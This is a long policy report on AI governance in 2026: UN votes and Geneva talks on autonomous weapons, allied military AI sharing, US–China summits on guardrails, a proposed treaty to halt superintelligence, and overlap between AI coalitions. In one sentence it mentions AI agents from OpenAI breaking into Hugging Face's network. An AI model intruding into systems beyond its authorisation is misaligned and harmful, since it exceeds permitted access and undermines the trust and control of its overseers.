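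Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in 2026 that negotiations begin. Excélsior reports that Brazil had already called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states in September. In October, 50 countries, including France, described human control over the use of force as "urgent". That is a weaker position than calling for binding rules, because a state can want human control but prefer to secure it through guidelines.

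The alternative is to rely on the existing laws of war. These prohibit attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians or that cause excessive civilian harm, whether or not the attacker uses AI. States that have joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether any new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined it but conducts its own reviews. In October 2026, the United States proposed a five-year process that would end in a non-binding text. Russia and Israel also oppose binding rules, and India has argued that a treaty would be premature.

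The two camps largely agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Most treaty supporters accepted the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution that affirms this. They disagree over whether that law is precise enough. A commander must judge whether the expected civilian harm from an attack is excessive, and the law does not specify how much of that judgement can go into software written months earlier. Each state reviews the weapons it wants to use, so countries can reach different answers. Governments usually keep the results of these reviews secret.

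A treaty would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone fire without human permission, with no visible change. The states most advanced in these weapons might also refuse to join. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives some hope, because it discouraged their use and sale even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. The comparison is imperfect because armies could replace mines with other weapons fairly easily, whereas many see autonomy as an advantage that will grow.

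China is harder to place. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", which she considers calculated ambiguity. China can side with the many developing countries that want a treaty without having to accept one, because the United States and Russia oppose it.

### UN votes from 2023 to 2026

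The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, on which every member state sits, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | Against at the latest stage shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Four states, including India and Russia |
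| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Not included | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The committee figures for 2023 come from the United Nations, and the later ones come from two articles by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Assembly's totals for 2023 and 2024 are in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and those for 2025 are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. News reports attribute the 2026 vote to the General Assembly, but its date, 29 October, suggests that it took place in the committee.

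Support for the resolutions is wide, and few countries have changed sides. Votes in favour rose from 152 to 166, which Human Rights Watch saw as "wide and growing" support, but the rise came from more countries taking part in the second vote. The share in favour slipped from 91% to 90%. In the committee, that share stayed between 91% and 93% in all four years.

A few important states changed position. The United States voted against the resolution in 2025 and 2026, but not in 2023 or 2024. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against it in 2025. India voted against it in 2023 but neither opposed it nor abstained in 2025. China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

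The resolution also changed, so some states may have been reacting to a new text. In 2023 it asked the secretary-general for a report, and in 2024 it arranged two days of consultations in New York. The 2025 version asked the Geneva talks to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 version urged states to negotiate. A government that never wanted a treaty could have supported the early texts and opposed the later ones without changing its position. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2024, before Trump returned to office, the United States was already vigorously resisting a mandate to negotiate. His return probably made American opposition more open.

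### The Geneva talks in 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

On 5 September, a group of experts under Dutch chairmanship agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards treaty talks. A shared definition is useful even without a treaty, because states had spent years disagreeing about which weapons they were discussing.

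The parties then met for a review conference from 16 November to decide whether to open negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline and told delegates to "seize this moment", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). About 100 states wanted binding rules. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected over procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia was using procedure to stop the EU from using the event to condemn the war in Ukraine, so not all of the obstruction was about AI.

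On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that they did not commit to making it binding. The result is closer to the US position on legal force but closer to the majority's on timing, since the United States had wanted five years. Beatrice Fihn, of the advocacy group Lex International, described the agreement as "pushing the can down the road". Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called it a "concrete result".

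Fihn's complaint is well founded, because two more years of talks will probably meet the same vetoes in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did on landmines, or ask the General Assembly for a mandate, which it can grant by vote. Either route would avoid a Russian or American veto but would make it easier for both countries to stay out of the resulting treaty. Many governments have preferred to keep the main military powers involved, even if that means a weak text.

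Ukraine is at war and its forces rely heavily on drones, but the Ukrainian news site LB.ua places it among the states that supported or were open to a protocol that would set limits.

### What NATO and AUKUS members share

Military alliances have made more progress in sharing AI than in agreeing on rules for it. In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reduction of bias. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate a system. Each ally applies the principles to its own forces, and they resemble the measures in the Political Declaration.

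Joint purchases may do more to standardize allied practice. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational command. The software combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff follow a battle, plan operations and choose targets. The purchase took about six months, which is fast for an alliance. Officers from many member states will learn the same procedures by using the system, but they will also depend on one American supplier.

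European NATO allies have some projects without the United States. The €1 billion NATO Innovation Fund invests in start-ups working on AI and other technologies. Its investors are 24 of the 32 allies, not including the United States, Canada or France.

AUKUS, the 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, covers AI and autonomy as well as nuclear-powered submarines. At a trial in Britain in April 2023, the three countries' forces exchanged AI models and retrained them while drones were in flight, so that the drones could recognise new targets. They have also worked on a common algorithm for the P-8A patrol aircraft that all three fly. It processes sound from the buoys each country drops to find submarines, so one country's crew can use data that another has collected.

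Even close allies limit what they share. A model trained on secret images can reveal what a country's sensors see, so sharing its weights may amount to sharing intelligence. Training data also come with restrictions set by whoever collected them, so a model trained on five sources may need five permissions. Since September 2024 the United States has let approved users in Australia and Britain receive most military technology without a licence, but it keeps a list of excluded technologies.

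Legal differences can also hinder military AI cooperation within AUKUS. Australia and Britain are parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, and the United States is not. Australian and British lawyers may therefore have to re-examine a targeting model that American lawyers have already approved. The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users also made no exception for Australian or British citizens. A military whose plans depend on an American commercial model has to allow for another such order.

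### Whether military allies vote together

American allies mostly do not vote with the United States on autonomous weapons. In the full UN General Assembly in 2025, the United States voted against the resolution on these weapons, as did Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. None of the other 31 NATO members opposed it. Poland and Türkiye abstained, and the remaining 29 either supported it or did not vote. Australia, Japan and South Korea also either supported it or did not vote.

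This is a change from 2023, when the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea jointly presented draft articles in Geneva that would have based limits on existing law. The allies have not obviously abandoned that position, since a government can think existing law is nearly sufficient and still see no harm in a resolution that calls for talks.

Russia's partners are only slightly more consistent. Belarus and North Korea have voted with Russia every year since 2024. But Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which belong to a Russian-led military alliance, neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2025. China abstained, while North Korea, its only formal treaty ally, voted against it.

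States split differently on nuclear weapons, and owning them predicted a state's vote better than its alliances did. In 2025 the Assembly also demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Britain and France joined the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea in opposing it. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either voted against or abstained, which means that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

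In those votes, nuclear powers seem to have objected mainly to the General Assembly setting conditions on their arsenals. The votes do not show that these countries want machines to launch missiles. Britain, France and the United States stated in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of such decisions, and the United States and China have since reached an understanding in Shenzhen on human control.

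Having advanced weapons is a weaker guide to how countries vote on autonomous weapons. Countries that have acquired advanced weapons are usually reluctant to limit them, yet Britain, France and South Korea all have large arms industries and did not oppose the 2025 resolution. The split over the resolution did not stop military cooperation either. NATO bought its American battle-management software in the same year that none of its other members voted with the United States.

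## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have reached a few understandings on AI with each other, outside the groups they lead. None is a treaty, and much of what the public knows about the latest ones comes from television interviews.

### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House described talks to reduce the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese statement only listed AI as an area for cooperation, along with subjects such as counter-narcotics. When delegations met in May 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser,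 thought Chinese officials saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed in Peru that November that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The agreement still allows AI to help detect a missile launch or suggest a response, as long as a person decides whether to fire. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The promise includes no means of verification and probably didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the talks stopped for about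 two years.

### Three summits in 2026

After President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would open a dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced it, so the American account came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He described "AI protocols" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and expected talks within four to eight weeks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the talks took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington.

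On 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that two days later both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The White House added that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

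An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misreading, though it does not stop either country from building or using anything. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's network, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether anyone had ordered the break-in.

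Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

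| Summit | Published by a government | Told to reporters | State of play in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China: a dialogue between governments | Bessent: "AI protocols" against the spread of powerful models | First talks held in September |
| Washington, September | Both: an incident channel and work on military crisis communications; United States: a further dialogue by November | Trump, during the visit: no guardrails expected | Channel not yet working in mid-November; no report of a separate dialogue session |
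| Shenzhen, November | China: Xi's call for coordination and human control | Trump: "guardrails"; Bessent: humans in military decisions | No agreed text and no date for one |

The talks are therefore the only part known to be operating. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact works only if the right officials are available, still in office and willing to talk to each other. Bessent had said before Shenzhen that the two sides would work out how to warn each other and share ways of testing advanced systems. Neither subject appears in Xinhua's account or in the published reports of what Bessent and Trump said afterwards.

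The leaders are due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, but does not list guardrails as a topic. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda, which makes a wider agreement on AI there less likely.

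### Two versions of the military understanding

Bessent gave two versions of the military understanding in the same interview. In the first, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" would begin without a human. The second version would allow a commander to launch a swarm of drones and leave the choice of every target to software. The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons is stricter because it requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

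Even the first version would allow a person to approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could start doing this under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. The United States has similar ambitions and announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

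### Mixed messages at home and to allies

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence. The next day he described the guardrails as something for "the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). These statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to a deal between two. In that case, the allies would have no part in writing the guardrails.

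Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department released its rule against Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but Xi still met Trump. China had focused mainly on export controls in the 2024 talks, so Xi's decision to go ahead is some evidence that Beijing now wants a safety dialogue even while the dispute over chips continues.

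The American cabinet is divided over selling those chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours the sales, while Bessent is more willing to restrict Chinese computing power, and Trump has acknowledged both views. Bessent now plays down the difference, and has also become the main American voice on AI talks with China. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development. Two bills from Senator Mark Kelly to protect human judgement in the armed forces have not passed.

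Chinese officials have shown no comparable split in public, but Chinese experts disagree about who should be involved. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign-policy institute, argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against a closed group and wants developing countries included. She also says China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. Sun would extend the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia. The three-way meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin after the Shenzhen talks was an obvious opportunity to include Russia, but the three sides agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

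Trump met allies in Manila before he went to China. KJZZ reports a trade document with Thailand from that stop but no consultation on AI, though officials may have briefed allies privately. Publicly, the allies learned of the military understanding from Bessent's interview. Britain and Australia, which develop military AI jointly with American forces, still have no text showing which of Bessent's two versions of the understanding applies.

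### A draft agreement led by both powers

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, put forward a much more ambitious plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition under an executive council whose first two members would be the United States and China. The council could admit other powerful states later but would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

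The main rules concern the computing operations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², developers could train freely.

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could reach it in a month. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

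To enforce the limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones and move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored sites. A cluster of 16 running at 40% of peak speed would need about five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The cluster rule therefore works well for enforcing the outright ban, but not for enforcing the requirement to seek approval for smaller runs.

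Better algorithms would weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² operations to match a model that takes 10²⁴ to train today. The draft would therefore also restrict research that advances general AI, and inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. States outside the coalition would face chip embargoes and sanctions, and members could disrupt a dangerous project if those measures failed.

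Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to rivals and create powers that a government could abuse. They think uncontrolled superintelligence is worse, and they would keep the halt in place for decades if necessary. They also concede that neither government was worried enough to agree to it in 2025. In the game-theoretic model of a moratorium, the country that was behind was harder to persuade, and that country would probably be China.

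The draft allows for stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A working incident channel would fit the first stage and would not require either country to accept the later ones, which include letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. It describes 15 ways the draft agreement could become unworkable, in four groups: chips that nobody can track, training limits that stop working, dangerous models that already exist, and politics. Barnett considers five of these almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model.

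The argument depends on restraint being much easier before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Its weights can fit in about a terabyte, and no government can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should prepare early. He recommends location tracking in new chips, a concentrated chip supply chain and direct exchanges between Washington and Beijing.

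Following his advice would require less than a halt and would also help with milder rules, but parts of it conflict in practice. Export controls keep chips out of places where inspectors might never find them, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200 chips as they tried to do this. If they succeed, the supply chain will be less concentrated and the United States will know less about where new chips go.

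### Whether each power can bring its partners

Both plans assume that other countries would follow. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition containing the two powers to attract "nearly all other states", with sanctions for those that hesitate. Barnett, more cautiously, thinks each power could plausibly bring in its allies, but that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries or if states became less clearly aligned. He co-authored the earlier draft, so the two works do not support the assumption independently.

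The assumption matters more because the limits are so strict that many countries could break them. If the 3,000 Nvidia chips planned for South Africa are as fast as H100s, they could reach the upper limit in about ten days. South Africa has joined WAICO but has no duty to follow China's policy on training models, so someone would have to persuade it to stay within the limits.

Recent behaviour suggests neither the United States nor China can rely on its partners. The United States' NATO allies did not join it in opposing the 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and two of them oppose the US bill on ASML. Among WAICO's signatories, Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica and Brazil is writing its own AI law.

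These examples mostly show partners refusing to follow one power acting alone. A joint demand would be harder to resist because a country could not turn to the other power for chips. Many governments might also welcome a halt. The six that signed the Paris Call already want developers to be able to shut models down, and the EU is seeking a global pact. These governments would be more likely to object to having no seat on the council than to the halt itself.

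The plan would also need rewards for joining. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure. But Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reports. If he carried this out, the United States would lose one of its best inducements, which drew the United Arab Emirates closer.

The closest precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted together. Nearly every country eventually joined, although the treaty recognises only five as nuclear-weapon states. China and France, an American ally, stayed out until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three are believed to have nuclear weapons. The two superpowers could bring in most of the world, but not several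 of the states most able to build the bomb. An AI agreement would have less time to win over such states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped advancing AI without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

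## How far memberships, laws and strategies overlap

Partners that resist Washington or Beijing on one issue may side with them on others. The table compares the memberships of 25 states and the EU to show how regular this pattern is. "Via EU" means the EU has signed or holds a seat but the state has not done so separately. A dash means no confirmed membership.

| State or bloc | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity statement | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO | BRICS | Institutes' network | Paris Call |
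|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
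| Israel | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Via EU | – |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Via EU | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Via EU | Yes |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
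| France | Via EU | Via EU | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Bahrain | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| China | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Russia | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Brazil | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Indonesia | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| South Africa | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kenya | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |

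Some columns are more reliable than others. The San Francisco names come from the State Department's release, which Tulsa Today reproduced, and the Paris names come from the Canadian prime minister's office, which A Haber cites. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named only a few of WAICO's founders, so the WAICO column uses SESEC's list. An independent tally in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* is consistent with the first 29 names on that list.

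The AI Opportunity column is the least complete. Middle East AI News reports that all Pax Silica members and Bahrain signed the statement. It has 35 signatures, so about ten more governments must have signed, and some of the dashes in that column may be wrong. Pax Silica has two members beyond the 24 whose accession is confirmed. Italy may be one of them, since Jewish Insider reported in June that Helberg expected it to join soon.

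The United States, Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have identical rows. India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differ from them only in belonging to BRICS instead of the institutes' network. Canada, a close American ally, has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Bean notes that critics fault the coalition for leaving out Canada and Mexico.

### The Jaccard index

The Swiss botanist Paul Jaccard devised a simple measure of overlap in the early twentieth century to compare the plants growing in different places. For two groups A and B:

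J(A, B) = members of both groups ÷ members of either group

The index is 0 if the groups share no members and 1 if they have exactly the same members. The Paris Call had six government signatories at its launch and the San Francisco Declaration had ten. No government signed both, so the index is 0/16, or 0. If only the Netherlands then joined the declaration, the index would be 1/16, or about 0.06. The total would stay at 16 because the Netherlands is already counted as a Paris Call signatory.

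News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign as well. If they did, the index would be 1/19, or about 0.05. The declaration would have more European support but a lower index, because three of the four new signatories are outside the Paris Call.

The next table applies the index to six of the groups, using the 24 confirmed members of Pax Silica and the 37 names on SESEC's list. It omits the AI Opportunity statement because too many of its signatories are unconfirmed. It counts ten BRICS members, excluding Saudi Arabia, whose status has been ambiguous since its invitation in 2023. The last column shows how many members two groups of the same sizes would share on average if each were a random selection from the 193 UN states and the EU.

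| Pair of groups | Shared members | Members of either | Index | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration and institutes' network | 6 | 14 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Pax Silica and San Francisco Declaration | 10 | 24 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| Pax Silica and institutes' network | 7 | 27 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| WAICO and BRICS | 7 | 40 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| Institutes' network and Paris Call | 2 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
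| Pax Silica and Paris Call | 3 | 27 | 0.11 | 0.7 |
| San Francisco Declaration and BRICS | 2 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Pax Silica and BRICS | 2 | 32 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| WAICO and institutes' network | 1 | 46 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| Pax Silica and WAICO | 1 | 60 | 0.02 | 4.6 |

The other five pairs share nobody.

The clearest sign of two camps is the small overlap between Pax Silica and WAICO, shown in the bottom row. If members were chosen at random, the two groups would share between four and five on average, but Kazakhstan is the only confirmed member of both. The probability of sharing one member or none by chance is about 3%. WAICO has a 38th founder that is not on SESEC's list. If that founder also belonged to Pax Silica, the groups would share two members, still far fewer than expected by chance.

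No state signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration, but this is much weaker evidence, although it looks more dramatic. Two groups of six and ten drawn at random from all states would have no member in common about 72% of the time. Most states were never likely to sign either text, though. If only 40 were realistic candidates, the figure would fall to about 15%, which is still high enough that the lack of overlap could easily be a coincidence.

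### What the index leaves out

How the EU is counted changes some results more than any single signature could. The table above counts it as one member. Counting it as 27 states raises the index for Pax Silica and the institutes' network from 0.26 to 0.70, because all 27 are in both. It lowers the index for the San Francisco Declaration and the network from 0.43 to 0.15, because the network gains many members that have not signed the declaration. Both methods are defensible, because the European Commission signed Pax Silica on behalf of all 27 states, but France, for example, has not signed it separately.

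The index also gives Costa Rica the same weight as the United States. Weighting each state by its share of the computing power in the UN panel's count would correct this. The United States has 75%, China 15% and all other states together 10%. The San Francisco Declaration and the institutes' network both include the United States, so their weighted index is at least 75/85, or 0.88. The network and the Paris Call share only Canada and France, so theirs is at most 10/85, or 0.12. But the weighted index mostly shows whether the United States belongs to both groups.

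The index also doesn't account for a text's legal force. A signature on WAICO's founding agreement, which is a treaty, counts the same as one on the Paris Call, which is a declaration. By late November only China and Russia were known to have approved the WAICO agreement. Counting approvals instead of signatures would leave WAICO with two members and no overlap with Pax Silica, although Kazakhstan's position would not have changed.

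Bilateral agreements are also missing, although Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* (2026) observes that Southeast Asian governments outside the coalition have prioritized binding arrangements. Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States, for instance, probably limits its choices more than signing Pax Silica would.

### What national strategies have in common

Governments can agree on AI policy without joining the same group. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) examines how far they agree. A search across 205 UN member and non-member states found 95 national AI strategies published by the end of 2025 and 30 more in preparation. The analysis covers 74 of the published strategies and three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union (AU) and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

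Faveri and Bhasin sorted the contents of each strategy into goals, approaches for reaching them, and principles to respect. They built their categories from the documents and coded implied meanings as well as explicit wording. They then charted how the categories spread over time and compared national strategies with one another and with their regional strategy.

Support for national AI research appears in 71 of the 74 strategies, and ethical use of AI appears in 68. Countries also agree strongly on economic competitiveness. They differ much more over human rights goals, public participation in AI governance, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without making the choices needed to put it into practice.

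The nearly universal themes are of little use for identifying blocs. For two strategies picked at random from the 74, there is a 92% chance that both support research and an 84% chance that both endorse ethical use, so American allies and Chinese partners would look alike on these themes. Disputed subjects, such as human rights and participation, would better test whether members of the same group think alike. The study's regional comparison does not test this for Pax Silica or WAICO, most of whose members joined after the study's data ended.

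Among the three regions, national strategies match the regional one most closely in the AU, even though the AU cannot make its members follow its strategy. EU countries agree with their regional strategy on regulation and the economy but diverge from it on human-centred principles, while the Nordic-Baltic results are mixed. The AU may have drawn on its members' ideas, since several of them, such as Egypt and Rwanda, published national strategies before it had one. EU governments also have less need to repeat in their strategies the protections that the AI Act already gives their citizens.

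Strategies take little effort to write, and a passing mention counts the same as a funded programme if both receive the same code. Similar texts may also reflect a shared fashion. Faveri and Bhasin caution that governments can respond to a problem in the same way at the same time without influencing one another.

### Coherence inside a national policy

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, look at a different kind of alignment: whether the parts of one country's strategy fit together. They take strategies from the OECD's AI policy database and compare three components:

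- objectives, such as competitiveness or ethical AI
- foresight methods, such as scenarios and expert panels
- instruments for carrying out the policy, such as research funding and regulation

Matrices and network analysis show how the components of AI strategies are linked. The most coherent strategies aim for competitiveness and connect that aim to substantial funding for innovation. A common weakness is stating an ethical aim without regulation to support it.

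The study sorts countries into "archetypes", which are not alliances. One country might want to lead in military AI and another to protect patients from faulty medical AI. If each funded its aim well, both would count as coherent, though they would have little reason to cooperate. Two close allies could share every objective but fall into different archetypes because only one had set aside the money. The archetypes therefore cannot be used to predict which countries will side with each other, but they might help predict which governments will keep their promises.

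Even that would need more evidence. The work is a preprint that gives its sample as "15-20" strategies, a surprising range for a finished analysis, and a few countries could change the pattern in a sample that small. It also examines plans, and a coherent strategy may still fail if a later government cuts its budget.

### What the rules require

Laws are better evidence of commitment than strategies. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty middle-power jurisdictions and recorded missing provisions as well as existing ones. Recording only existing provisions can make a country with one vague clause look as well protected as one with a full set of duties.

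Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the study's four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only five have more than one provision in every area. The prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to concern what someone does with an AI system as what the system can do. A rule against using AI for fraud, for example, usually applies once someone has tried it, while a limit on dangerous abilities could apply before the system is released.

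Many governments have also assigned AI to existing regulators. Four in five of the bodies in the study have mandates older than general-purpose AI, and incident reports often go through channels built for other purposes. Two countries may therefore have similar AI rules without coordinating on AI, because they already had similar data-protection or financial regulators.

The study's twenty jurisdictions are not a random sample and exclude the United States and China, so the study cannot show by itself whether capable states regulate more or less than others. The classification also depends on outside estimates of how much compute each country's developers have used. Schwab and colleagues draw the line at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and better estimates could move a country across that line.

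All three studies find that governments express concern about AI more readily than they create duties. This agreement is fairly convincing because the methods differ so much. One study examines themes in strategies, one examines links within strategies, and one examines provisions in legal texts. The agreement would be more convincing if the studies were fully independent, but all three use government documents, and probably some of the same ones.

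### Whether shared supply brings shared rules

Pax Silica's members have very different laws, from the EU's binding duties and fines to Britain's lack of any general AI statute. WAICO's members are no more alike, since Vietnam's law and Brazil's bill resemble the EU's more than China's. Vietnam's approach to regulation is closer to the EU's than Japan's is, although Japan and the EU are in the same supply coalition.

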